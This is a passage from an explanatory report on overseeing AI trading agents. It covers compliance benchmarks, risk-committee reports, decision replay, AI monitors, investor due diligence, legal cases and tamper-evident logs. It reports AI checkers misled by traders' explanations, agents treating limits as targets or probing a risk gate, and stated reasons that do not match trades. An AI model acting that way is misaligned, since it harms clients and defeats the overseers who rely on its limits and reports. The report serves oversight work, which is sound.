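0.4 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × share of limits judged correctly

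Bek and colleagues tested nine models but left one out of the averages because it scored zero on everything. The other eight averaged 0.597 without help and 0.651 when they wrote their own instructions first. They averaged 0.775 when given procedures written by people and calculation programs that had been tested.

These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of portfolios judged correctly. If a portfolio breaks one of five limits and the model misses the breach, it wrongly declares the portfolio compliant but judges the other four limits correctly. It scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for an answer that a risk manager would regard as a complete failure.

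The models were worse at repairing breaches than at detecting them. On 40 further tasks, they had to propose trades that would bring a portfolio back within its mandate without unnecessary trading. Their average score was 0.438 without help and 0.558 with the procedures and programs.

Bek and colleagues ran each task only once per model and condition. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than those in TradeGauntlet and *ReguSim*, so current models may do better. The test also did not separate the benefit of the written procedures from the benefit of the programs. Even so, ordinary software remains the better check for numerical limits.

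A model that checks another model's orders can also be misled by the trader's explanation. *ReguSim* asked four language models to review 256 recorded orders, half of which broke a rule or exceeded the account's resources. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. It accepted only 2 when the prompt told it to check the order and the explanation against the account's figures. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind.

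The result comes from one model, but the precaution takes little effort. A firm can have the checker decide before it sees the trader's explanation and require it to compare the order with each relevant limit.

Language models also did worse than a much simpler method at spotting market manipulation in artificial trading records. The four models scored between 61% and 71% on F1, a measure that combines the share of suspicious trades a system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 89% using 17 figures calculated from the same records.

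The comparison somewhat favoured the statistical method, which learned from 900 labelled examples while the language models received none. But the language models also relied on clues that a real account would not provide, scoring 8 to 18 percentage points higher when account names in the records hinted at each trader's role.

### From simulation to live trading

A good result in one of these tests may not carry over to a live desk. The trained policy's purchases never moved prices, and the Claude models traded a single instrument for 12 minutes at a time. A live agent may run for months, receive late or missing data, and move the market with its own orders. A test could also make an agent look worse than it would on a live desk, since *ReguSim* included two deliberate price shocks in ten days, and an ordinary fortnight would test the rules less often.

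There is less evidence from trading with real money. DXRG's agents traded customers' funds, but its settlement rate is not comparable to the rejection rates from the simulations.

Researchers have begun to build tests specifically for mandates. RISCTrade, a July 2026 benchmark cited by Nandi and colleagues, measures whether language models comply with a risk mandate while trading in several markets. It is closer to a real desk's problem than a test of self-matching, because a mandate limits the whole portfolio over time.

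The wider research on AI trading often omits details needed to judge compliance. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 in which a system chose trades and the researchers evaluated the results, mostly in backtests or simulations. Only 50 of the 80 reported keeping the test period separate from the earlier data used to develop the system. Without that separation, a system may appear to handle a crisis well because it was developed on data from that crisis.

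Only 47 of the 80 studies reported trading costs, and 47 explained how orders were executed. Costs matter because constant trading can hurt an account that stays within every limit on its holdings, as it did in OpenPM. Execution rules matter because a portfolio can be within its limit at the price when the agent places an order but over it at the price when the order is filled. If a study does not state which price it used, readers cannot tell which one its breach rate is based on.

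## How can a risk committee tell whether the mandate is being kept?

Test results show how an AI trader behaved before it handled real money. Once the desk is live, a risk committee that meets once a month doesn't see the orders and has to rely on records. It needs to compare a full description of the system it approved with regular reports on what the desk has done since.

### What the committee approves

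For an AI trader, a committee has to approve the mandate and everything that can change a decision, whereas for a human trader it approves a person and a set of limits. For a language-model agent, that means the exact model version, the prompt, the tools, the data sources and the software that turns the model's reply into an order. For a trained policy, it includes the file of learned parameters, and for a conventional algorithm, the code and its settings.

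The CFA Institute opinion article *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) argues that once a system trades on its own, the decision that matters is its design rather than any one trade. Limits and escalation triggers should therefore go through the same approval as an investment policy statement, and no single team should be able to quietly increase the system's autonomy.

The committee should see test results for this version of the system under this mandate, including the sessions that failed or never finished. In its draft guidance, the FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results, where possible. Otherwise, a firm that finds a 6% rejection rate may convince itself that 6% is acceptable.

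The approval should also name the people responsible. FMSB wants one owner for the system's code and another for its use in the business. Under the FSB's draft, staff who did not design the system would monitor it after launch, because they are more likely to judge it objectively.

The committee should write the conditions for suspension before the desk has made any money, because a profitable system is hard to switch off. Whether or not it is profitable, the example desk might have to stop after any completed active breach, or if the running version differs from the approved one. It might also have to stop if nobody can explain by the next morning why its records differ from the custodian's.

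### The regular report

Risk staff outside the trading business should compile the report from the records of the gate, the brokers and the custodian. In 2012, JPMorgan's staff circulated reports of breaches to little effect, so each item in the report also needs a threshold at which a named person must act.

| Item | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of each limit | A desk that habitually trades close to a limit | End-of-day figures miss a peak at noon |
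| Active breaches | A faulty gate, or a way around it | Zero may show only that the gate works |
| Passive breaches | Slow correction after prices or cash move | The label can excuse an agent that always buys up to the limit |
| Rejected orders, by reason | What the agent tried to do | One decision retried 200 times counts as 200 rejections |
| Overrides | A limit that does not suit the strategy, or a manager who approves everything | Zero may mean that the limits are too loose to matter |
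| Limit increases | A gradual growth in the desk's authority | Use of the limit falls although the risk has not |
| Changes to model, prompt or tools | A system that differs from the approved one | The list omits changes that nobody recorded |
| Unexplained profit | Missing trades, wrong prices or hidden positions | Two errors can cancel out |
| Differences from outside records | Trades that are missing or never happened | Harmless timing differences can bury a real error |

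CFA Institute's article recommends that the committee ask how often an agent operates near its limits. A desk with a 9.5% holding under a 10% cap, for example, is using 95% of its limit. An agent that always holds 9.9% may have good reasons, or it may be treating the maximum as a target, as DXRG's agents did before launch. Staying that close to the cap will also cause frequent passive breaches. If the rest of the account does not move, a 9.9% holding passes 10% after its price rises by only 1.1%, while a 9% holding needs a rise of about 12%. When passive breaches are common, the committee should check how close to the cap the agent was buying.

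A portfolio can also become riskier without any breach. Suppose the desk has 4% of its portfolio in each of 25 companies in January and 10% in each of ten companies in June, and every order passed the gate. The concentration score (the sum of the squared portfolio fractions) has risen from 0.04 to 0.10. The report should show measures like this over many months, because the change in any one month may look ordinary.

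Raising a limit makes the report look better. If the committee raises the company cap from 10% to 12%, a holding of 11.5% is no longer a breach and appears as 96% of the limit. CFA Institute's article warns that firms widen settings to reduce overrides and never tighten them again. The report can make this visible by also showing use of the original limit, which here would be 115%.

The Two Sigma modeller did not seek approval for his changes, so a list of approved changes would not have included them. It is better to have software calculate a digital fingerprint of the model file, prompt and settings each morning and compare it with the approved one. This works only for files the firm holds. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, points out that a system may behave differently after its underlying model changes, even though employees see the same interface. For models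 it does not hold, the firm can send the same test questions every day and look for a shift in the answers, although it could miss a subtle change.

Unexplained profit is the part of the result that the recorded positions don't explain. Suppose the account gained $1.9 million in a month. Price changes on the recorded holdings explain $1.5 million, dividends add $0.1 million and trading costs subtract $0.1 million, which leaves $0.4 million unexplained. The cause may be an out-of-date price or a trade missing from the records. Staff should investigate an unexplained gain as thoroughly as an unexplained loss, because Kerviel's hidden positions were profitable for a time.

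### Reconstructing a decision

A later audit cannot prevent a fast loss, but the firm still needs records to find the fault, decide whether to restart and perhaps compensate a client. An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) is therefore only partly right when it argues that nobody can audit systems after the event if they operate at machine speed.

To replay an agent's decision, a firm must store the original input, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions and the settings, according to *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026). It must also store an ordered record of each attempt, including every tool call, what the agent sent and received, any error, the final answer and how the software interpreted that answer. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, similarly recommends logging trading agents' prompts, retrieved material and tool calls.

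A trading firm should also record the prices and holdings the agent saw, the limits in force, the gate's response and the broker's confirmations, all timed by the same clock. It has to keep the contents as well as their digital fingerprints (hashes), because a fingerprint can show that a news article has changed since the trade but not what the agent originally read.

Logs can easily omit important details. In some of Khatchadourian's experiments, the software recorded a default decision when it could not extract one from the model's reply, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own choices. On a trading desk, software that recorded "hold" after every unreadable reply would make a malfunctioning agent look as if it were choosing to hold.

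A firm can replay an agent's decision with live tools or with the results saved from the original run. Saved results are better for investigating a past trade, because live tools may return today's prices and the agent may decide differently because the data changed. However, the agent may request something it did not request the first time, so the firm needs a rule for requests that have no saved result.

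FMSB regards reproducible outputs as a minimum requirement for validating a model. If a conventional algorithm or a trained policy produces a different order when rerun on the same inputs, the firm has probably misidentified the version or data it was using. Mondaq's *AI Model Validation In Regulated Financial Firms* explains that language-model agents are harder to validate this way because their answers vary.

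A replay should compare the agent's actions as well as its decision, because an agent can reach the same decision through different actions. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of language models on invented compliance and data-repair cases. On the data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but it used the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case with a negative trade price, the model quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. Newer models on a trading desk may behave differently.

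Replaying a decision many times from its saved inputs can show how typical it was. If the agent buys the same shares in 46 of 50 replays, the original purchase was typical of the system, but if it buys them in only 2, the purchase was unusual and the agent could easily have acted differently that day.

The agent's written explanation does not prove why it traded, because the model generates it as text that may not match the process that produced the order. If the agent wrote that it bought shares because an analyst had upgraded them, the firm can remove the upgrade from the saved inputs and rerun the decision 50 times. If the agent still buys in 45 of those runs, the upgrade probably wasn't necessary for the decision to buy, though this test does not identify the real cause.

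The firm can also check whether the upgrade existed. Khatchadourian separates this from the question of whether the upgrade affected the decision, because evidence can support a statement that had no effect on the decision. The FSB's draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision point. These records can give investigators useful leads, but FMSB is right to put more weight on monitoring what complex models do than on trying to explain them.

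### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 500 test sessions without a breach. Its true breach rate could still be above zero. If p is the chance of a breach in one session and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record over n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

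If a desk completes 500 sessions without a breach, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach rate is about 3/500, or 0.6% per session. The numerator is 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At one session per trading day, the bound equals 1.5 breaches in a 250-day year. Reducing it to one breach in ten years would take 7,500 clean sessions, or 30 years of daily trading. A single breach in the 500 sessions would raise the bound to about 0.95%, or 2.4 breaches a year.

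A gate can keep completed trades within the mandate whatever the agent does, so the bound is more useful if the committee counts serious attempts that should almost never happen, such as trying to send an order around the gate.

The bound is too optimistic if the sessions are related. Suppose the firm produced its 500 sessions by replaying 25 market days 20 times each. If the day alone determined whether the agent broke a limit, the firm would really have only 25 observations, and the bound would be about 11%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of sessions is

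effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of sessions per market day, and r is the correlation between sessions on the same day. With m = 20 and r = 0.1, the 500 sessions give about as much evidence as 172 independent ones. The bound rises to 1.7%, or about four breaches a year. The firm cannot estimate r from a clean record because there are no breaches to compare. It could estimate r from near misses instead or, to be cautious, count each market day as a single observation.

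The sessions must also resemble the conditions the desk will face. Yıldız and colleagues' trained policy broke its mandate far more often on crisis days than on other days. If only 20 of the 500 clean sessions simulated a crisis, the upper bound on the breach rate in a crisis session is about 14%. The committee should therefore see separate counts for calm and stressed markets.

A new model, prompt or tool can change an agent's behaviour, so a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it, and the count of trading days without a breach restarts at zero for each new version. This may tempt a firm to delay a useful security fix to preserve a long record. Replaying old sessions with the new version builds a record faster than live trading, which would take two years to cover 500 trading days. The replays are a fair test only if the developers did not use those sessions to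 adjust the new version. Some changes, such as a new colour scheme on the monitoring screen, need no restart, and the committee should define these in advance.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

Because no test can rule out breaches, the firm should increase the agent's authority in stages. The table shows an example plan for the $100 million desk.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it needs to move on |
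|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trade without real money | Attempted breaches below a preset rate in both calm and crisis sessions |
| Approved orders | Trade $5 million, with a person approving each order | 20 days in which all records match the custodian's |
| Small standing mandate | Trade $5 million without approval, in orders of up to $100,000 | 60 days with no suspension, and a successful test of the kill switch |
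| Higher limits | Trade $25 million, then $100 million | Trading costs close to the forecast at each size |
| Suspension | Send no orders | A known cause, a repair and new tests in simulation |

Under the plan, a person approves each order at first and later can only intervene. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises a similar scale from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators: systems that act only if a person approves, systems that act unless a person disapproves, and systems that act without human involvement. On a fast desk, being able to disapprove may make little difference, because an order can be filled before anyone has read it.

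The small live account provides little statistical evidence about breaches. After 60 days without a breach, the 95% upper bound on the daily chance of one is still about 5%, or about 12 breaches a year. The account is useful because it exposes problems that a simulation may omit, such as late data, partly filled orders and lost connections. It cannot show how the full desk would affect prices, since a $100,000 order may barely move a share price that a $2 million order would move. The plan therefore has an intermediate step at $25 million.

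Good returns alone are a poor reason to give an agent more money, so a risk committee should examine its decisions too. *AStockArena* (2026) tested 13 language-model agents in a simulated Chinese stock market and audited their decisions with up to eight checks. The audit found at least one gap at 781 of the 1,070 points where the agents traded (73%), with rates for individual models ranging from 52% to 91%. These rates are high partly because failing any one check counts as a gap. If all eight checks applied and each failed independently 15% of the time, the total would also be about 73%. A gap is also not necessarily a breach of a mandate.

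The firm can withdraw authority in steps too. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lists restricting an agent's permissions, reconfiguring or retraining it, suspending it and retiring it. The FSB's draft adds closer human oversight or a temporary restriction to lower-risk work. If the example agent repeatedly tries to exceed the technology limit, the duty manager could bar it from buying technology shares while engineers investigate. If the running version does not match the approved one, the manager should suspend the agent at once, because the firm no longer knows what is trading.

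### Human reviewers

A human reviewer may notice that a trade makes no sense for the client even though it passes every numerical check. According to CNA, the final FSB guidance calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. But reviewers can trust a machine's output too much, a tendency known as automation bias. They can also receive so many alerts that they dismiss them all at once, as Citigroup's trader did in 2022.

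Rare errors make this worse. Suppose an agent sends 1,500 orders a week and one of them is seriously wrong. An alert system has a 90% chance of catching it and wrongly flags 2% of the good orders. In an average week, the reviewer receives about 30 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 97% of the time.

Past failures show that people miss warnings. A firm can measure how often its own reviewers miss bad orders by planting some in the review queue and making sure the gate blocks any that the reviewers approve. Even if a reviewer catches all 20 planted orders, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 14%. The FSB's draft also recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, which gives them a reason to slow down.

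If people approve only the few trades that are large or hard to reverse, they can check a sample of the rest afterwards. If a fault affects 1% of the 6,000 orders in a month, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including a faulty one. A sample of 300 raises the chance to 95%, but takes ten times as much work. A firm with few reviewers should check a smaller random sample plus unusual orders.

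### AI monitors

AI monitors can read far more than people can. The FSB's draft notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and that monitoring it effectively may require another AI system. On the example desk, a monitor could read every tool call and alert the duty manager if the agent looked for a way around the gate.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested language models as auditors of trading records. The models often found clear evidence, such as orders that a risk gate had changed, but adversarial wording easily misled them. One trap was treating results from a stress simulation as a reliable measure of trading costs. The monitor should therefore check claims in an agent's log against the broker's data wherever possible.

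Errors that the monitor shares with the trading agent are a more serious problem. Suppose 60 of the month's 6,000 orders are wrong. A monitor that misses 10% of errors would miss six. But if the monitor uses the same model as the trading agent, it may misread the same instruction and miss 60% of the errors, or 36 orders. A test with errors chosen by engineers might still show a miss rate of 10%. The firm should therefore test the monitor on mistakes the trading agent has made, and use a different model or method for the monitor where it can.

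Shankar, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, argues that oversight should be judged by its independence from the system it oversees. He objects to examples in the draft in which the AI's own signals, such as a low confidence score, trigger human intervention. His objection is sound, because an agent that is confidently wrong would not trigger intervention this way. The firm can keep such triggers as extra warnings, but it also needs triggers based on outside facts, such as the size of an order or a mismatch with the custodian's records.

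FMSB warns that AI inside the control layer could create new or greater risks for the financial system. To limit these risks, a firm can allow the AI monitor to hold an order or alert a person, but not to release an order the gate has rejected. A false alarm may delay a good trade or leave a hedge incomplete, so the duty manager must be able to review held orders quickly.

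## How can an outside investor check an AI-run desk?

A pension fund that gives money to an AI-run desk sees almost none of the records the manager's risk committee relies on. The manager holds the gate's log, the model and the test results, and decides how much to share. The investor can learn little from good returns, because a strategy like the option selling described earlier can profit on 99.5% of days while taking far too much risk. How much the investor can check for itself depends mainly on who holds the assets.

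### Separate accounts and pooled funds

In a separately managed account, the investor owns the shares and cash, and its own custodian holds them. The manager can trade but cannot withdraw anything. Each day the custodian can send the investor the completed trades and closing positions, and the investor can check them against the mandate's limits with its own software. If a faulty gate let the example desk hold 11.4% of the account in one company, the investor could find out within a day or so without asking the manager.

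In a pooled fund, many investors share one portfolio that the fund owns. An investor cannot set its own limits. It typically receives a monthly valuation of its stake, a report written by the manager, and audited accounts once a year. If a holding rose from 9% to 14% of the portfolio on the 10th of the month and returned to 9% by the 25th, the month-end report would not show the increase.

Three outside firms check parts of the picture.

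| Firm | What it verifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The shares and cash it holds, and the trades it settles | Assets held elsewhere |
| Administrator | The fund's value and each investor's share of it | Breaches between valuation dates |
| Auditor | Whether the annual accounts give a fair picture | A breach that began and ended within the year |

The accuracy of the administrator's valuation depends on the prices it uses. Large companies' shares have a public price, but for a thinly traded bond the administrator may have to use the manager's own estimate. Auditors ignore errors too small to matter to a reader of the accounts. If they set that threshold at 1% of the fund's value, the accounts of a $100 million fund could contain a $1 million error and still receive a clean opinion. A hedge fund that borrows or sells short keeps much of its portfolio with prime brokers,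 the banks that lend it money and shares, so an investor needs records from all of them.

Some custodians and administrators will, for a fee, check whether a desk has stayed within its mandate's limits. But they normally don't see the orders that the gate rejected or the model that chose the trades.

### Unilever against Merrill Lynch

A dispute from before AI trading shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether a manager kept to its mandate. Mercury Asset Management began managing money for Unilever's British pension fund in 1987. According to vLex's *Negligence Actions Against Pension Fund Managers*, Mercury had a written benchmark, objectives and guidelines from the start of 1997. Merrill Lynch bought Mercury later that year.

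Between January 1997 and March 1998, the £1 billion portfolio fell 10.5% behind its benchmark. The pension fund sued for £130 million. Its trustees claimed that lax controls had let a young fund manager, Alistair Lennard, run the portfolio too riskily for the targets they had set, the NZ Herald reported. Merrill denied negligence, blamed extraordinary market conditions and countersued for £580,000 in unpaid fees, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Unilever, Merrill Come to Terms on Landmark Suit*.

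The fund also claimed that Mercury had agreed to a limit on how far it could fall behind the benchmark (Euromoney's *Are you two still fighting?*). Such a limit is hard to enforce because it applies to a result that no manager fully controls and no pre-trade gate can check. It is better to limit the risk that produces the result. Investors often do this with tracking error, which measures how much the gap between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's tends to vary over a year.

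Suppose a manager with no skill runs a tracking error of 3%, and the gaps follow a normal distribution. Over 15 months, the typical gap is 3% × √1.25, or about 3.4%. The chance of falling at least 10.5% behind is roughly one in 1,100. With a tracking error of 6%, it is about one in 17. A shortfall that large therefore suggests the manager took more than 3% of risk, but doesn't prove it. An investor with daily holdings could have estimated the risk at the time and objected long before the shortfall reached 10.5%.

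The trial began in October 2001 and ended in a settlement after eight weeks. Merrill admitted no liability and paid an estimated £70 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001). Before the trial, it had reportedly offered £20 million while the fund held out for about £75 million (PLANSPONSOR's *Landmark Pension Suit Looms*). The payment was close to the fund's demand, so Merrill probably saw a real risk of losing. But because the case settled, the court did not rule on a manager's duties. CMS's *Financial services suing fund managers* reports that the expected flood of similar claims never came, and that only the Sainsbury's pension fund was known to have recovered anything.

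Professional Pensions' *MLIM Mayall negligent* describes how Merrill also accused the pension fund of contributory negligence and attacked its chief investment officer in court. If an investor demands daily data from an AI-run desk but never reads it, the manager could likewise accuse the investor of contributory negligence.

### Tyndaris against VWM

The second dispute concerned what a manager had told an investor about an AI system. In 2017, Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for a company called VWM. VWM wanted no human intervention in the trading, to remove emotion and bias. The trades were to follow signals from the K1 supercomputer, which was supposed to predict market sentiment by applying machine learning to news and social media. Tyndaris said it had tested K1 extensively on past data and in live trading.

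Trading began in December 2017. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), written by lawyers who had reviewed both sides' court filings, VWM lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

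The parties disagreed about how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The manager of an AI-run desk may be negligent if they step in too rarely, but stepping in often may break a promise that the system trades alone. The contract should therefore state when people may override the model and require the manager to report each override.

A percentage loss limit has to state which amount the percentage applies to. The account's positions were sized on a notional amount that peaked at $2.5 billion. A 2% daily loss limit on that amount would allow a loss of $50 million, so it would not have stopped the account on 14 February, when it lost $20 million. If an investor had deposited only $250 million to support positions of that size, the same loss would have been 8% of its money.

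The case was due for trial in mid-2020, but the parties appear to have settled first, and no court ruled on VWM's allegations. Simmons & Simmons doubted that blaming the computer would succeed in court, and advised managers to write a document that accurately explains the model, its data, its testing and how much humans oversee it. An investor should also attach that document to the contract, so that a false statement in it is a breach.

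### False claims about AI

Regulators have acted against firms that did not have the AI they advertised. In March 2024, the SEC settled cases with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability and kept making the claims after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

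In October 2024, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, its chief executive and a board member over false claims that the firm used AI to trade automatically for clients. The two men had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors. They paid $310,000 in penalties, and the chief executive also gave up about $214,000 in gains and interest. In December 2025, the SEC sued a group of supposed crypto platforms and investment clubs, alleging that they had attracted retail investors with supposedly AI-generated tips and taken more than $14 million from them.

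These cases show that an investor should first establish whether the AI exists and does what the manager claims, since none of them involved a real AI system that exceeded its limits. One direct test is to pick a past trade from the custodian's records and ask to watch the manager rerun the decision from its saved inputs.

### What the questionnaires ask

Large investors usually begin with a due-diligence questionnaire. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), which represents hedge funds and similar managers, publishes a widely used one. The latest edition adds more than 100 questions (AIMA, 2025). AIMA's announcement of the main changes lists outsourcing and technology risks, leverage and liquidity, but not AI.

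Under AIMA's *Models and systematic trading*, managers who use models or trade systematically fill in an additional module. The module covers conventional algorithms, trained policies and language-model agents, so an investor has to ask which of them chooses the trades. AIMA's *Due Diligence Questionnaires* describes the questionnaire as an early step that investors use to plan further questions and cross-check information from other sources.

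According to Cambridge Associates' *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026), investment consultants' reviews of a manager's operations now cover its use of AI and whether its policies and controls appear sufficient to protect confidential information. That check suits a manager whose analysts paste documents into a chatbot, but it is too narrow for an AI-run desk, because an agent can protect confidential information and still buy too much of one company. CFA Institute's *5 Conversations to Test Whether Your Asset Manager’s AI Adds Value* offers investors questions to separate useful AI from marketing.

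An investor should add questions whose answers it can check. It could ask how many orders the gate rejected last quarter and request the log for a day it chooses. It could also ask when the trading model last changed and what the desk would do if the supplier withdrew the model tomorrow.

### The contract

The investment guidelines should state the limits exactly as the gate applies them, with the same data sources and definitions. Otherwise the manager's software may report that the desk complied while the investor's software finds a breach.

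Contracts often require the manager to report a breach promptly after discovering it, which gives the manager a reason not to look. A better clause requires the manager to check for breaches every trading day and report any by the next business day, with the cause and the correction.

The contract must also state how to calculate compensation. Suppose a faulty gate lets the agent buy $1.4 million too much of one company, and the shares fall 20% before the manager sells the excess. The loss is $280,000. If the benchmark fell 5% in the same period, the manager may argue that the money would have lost $70,000 in the benchmark anyway and offer $210,000. Either method can be fair if the parties choose it in advance. The investor should keep any gain from a breach and not let the manager subtract it from the loss on another. Many contracts make managers liable only for negligence or worse, which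 is hard to prove when nobody can explain a model's decision. For active breaches of numerical limits, the investor should ask for a term that requires compensation without proof of fault.

Notice of material model changes requires a definition of "material". The writer of CFA Institute's *Did the Manager Change the Model or Just the Settings?* has read dozens of letters in which systematic managers explained their losses. The improvements they promised almost always altered settings, such as a tighter risk target, and left the model's assumptions alone. A manager could use the same distinction to avoid giving notice, although a changed setting can transform a portfolio. It is safer to define a material change by its effect. The manager would run the old and new versions on the same past days and calculate

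D = ½ × the sum, over all holdings, of |new weight − old weight|

If the old version holds ten companies at 10% each and the new one replaces two of them, D is 20%. The contract might require 30 days' notice whenever the average D exceeds 10%. Because a language-model agent's answers vary, the manager should also measure D between two runs of the old version. If that is 8%, a D of 10% between the old and new versions is weak evidence that the update changed anything. With this clause, the manager of a trained policy that retrains every night can avoid sending 250 notices a year. The clause would not have exposed the unauthorised changes at Two Sigma, so the investor also needs the right to have a reviewer confirm which version is running.

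Audit rights should specify which logs they cover, how long the manager must keep them, and how quickly it must produce them. An investor might receive monthly counts of rejected orders and have an outside reviewer inspect the full log once a year and after any serious breach.

An investor with a separate account has its own kill switch, because it can tell its custodian to stop accepting the manager's instructions. Orders already in the market must still be dealt with. Leaving a pooled fund takes much longer. If a fund allows withdrawals each quarter with 60 days' notice, an investor who discovers a problem on 2 February has missed the deadline for the end of March and must wait until 30 June. A negotiated right to leave early after a serious breach would help, but other investors might bear the cost of selling assets quickly to pay for the exit.

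Many funds also have a key-person clause, which lets investors leave, or suspends new investments, if a named manager departs. An AI-run desk needs an equivalent for the model. The clause could apply if the supplier withdraws the model or cuts off the firm's access to it, if the manager replaces the model, or if the people who can stop and restart the desk leave. The agent would then stop opening new positions, the duty manager would run the portfolio, and investors could withdraw without penalty unless they approved a tested replacement.

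Managers will reasonably object that language models change often, and that a fund that upgraded four times a year would give everyone four free exits. The parties could limit the clause to replacements that exceed the threshold for D or fail the agreed tests.

### Sealed records

An investor with a right to see the logs still needs to know that nobody has rewritten them. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, test language models as portfolio managers and seal each decision into a hash chain. Each digital fingerprint (hash) in the chain depends partly on the one before. In simplified form, the fingerprint for round t is

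h_t = H(h_(t−1), what the agent saw in round t, what it decided)

where H is the hash function. If a manager later changes a losing "buy" in round 7 to "hold", the stored fingerprint no longer matches. The manager could replace that fingerprint, but then round 8 would not match, and so on to the end.

However, the manager could recalculate every fingerprint from round 7 onwards, or replace the whole record. Qu and Chen acknowledge that their chain doesn't protect against this, because nothing outside the record anchors it. A simple remedy is for the manager to send the investor the latest fingerprint every evening. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed mandates on AI agents, instead uses an outside service to timestamp batches of records. It also records which version of the mandate applied to each decision.

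An unaltered record can still be misleading. Qu and Chen ran six models for 18 trading days through a broker's practice account, and every chain passed verification. When two of the models worked without a fixed procedure, they made no trades in 17 of their 36 daily rounds because one ran out of permitted tool calls before delivering its portfolio and the other replied in an invalid format. The software kept the old portfolio each time, which made the failures look like cautious decisions to hold.

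The agents' explanations had a similar problem. In a year-long test on past prices, a separate language model judged how well each portfolio followed from the agent's own analysis, and the average score was 2.12 out of 5. Among the configurations that worked reliably, the one with the highest return for its risk was also the least consistent with its stated reasons. An investor can use the seal to confirm that the agent wrote the explanation at the time, but not that its trades followed from it.

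The investor must check the sealed record against the custodian's. If the sealed record shows a purchase of 10,000 shares but the custodian received 12,000, the chain will still verify even though the record is wrong. The investor can find trades with no sealed decision by tracing each of the custodian's trades back to the sealed record, and can find recorded trades that never happened by tracing each sealed decision to the custodian's record.

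Accounts that several clients share need one more check. Qu and Chen ran 12 simulated portfolios of $1 million each inside one broker account and tracked each portfolio's holdings in their own ledgers. A manager who did this with real clients could wait to see which trades made money and assign those to a favoured client. To prevent this, the manager should seal each order's division between clients before sending it.

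### Proof without disclosure

Some managers will refuse to show even a reviewer how they trade. A zero-knowledge proof could let them show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) proposes one for a trained policy that sells 100,000 shares on two exchanges over a simulated day. The policy chooses when, where and at what price to sell, but not whether to sell.

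For each minute and each exchange, the proof would show that

v ≤ 0.10 × V and p ≥ 0.995 × P

Here v is the number of shares the policy tried to sell, V is the total number the market traded, p is the lowest price the policy would accept, and P is the best price on offer from buyers. If the market traded 50,000 shares in a minute and the policy sold 4,200, the investor would see the 50,000 and learn that the policy had kept to its limit of 5,000, but would not see the 4,200. The proof would also show that the policy had obeyed a ban on trading with itself.

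A program called a shield corrected any order that broke these limits. With the shield, the policy had no breaches in 100 simulated days, while a version without it averaged 1.7 a day. When Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through a run, the policy soon sold about 20% of one minute's trading volume. An investor would therefore want proof of compliance for every minute of the day.

But Borjigin and He did not generate any cryptographic proofs. They checked the trading logs in the ordinary way and passed them to a mock verifier. Their claim that the method provides "irrefutable evidence of compliance" would be too strong even with real proofs, because the manager chooses which trades to include. If the manager leaves out an order that broke the limit, the proof for the remaining orders is still valid. *Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading* (2021) acknowledges a similar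 weakness in its own system.

The custodian could close most of this gap by publishing a fingerprint of the complete list of settled trades. The manager would then prove that the trades behind that fingerprint met the limits. The investor would still have to trust the custodian's list and make sure no other account existed. This is unnecessary in a separate account, where the investor already sees the trades, but would be more useful in a pooled fund. A proof, like the gate, could not cover the purpose clause.

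Other proofs cover the model rather than the limits. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a trading agent that supplies evidence with each trade that the decision came from the declared set-up, including a reply from Claude Haiku 4.5. This evidence would help expose a firm that only pretends to use AI. But a manager that doesn't have to record every request could query the model 20 times and submit only the answer it liked.

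*Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (2025) suggests that developers could prove their test results to a fund without revealing the strategy. These proofs have a similar weakness. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who tries 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes, and could then give the fund a genuine proof of that result.

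### Secrecy and cost

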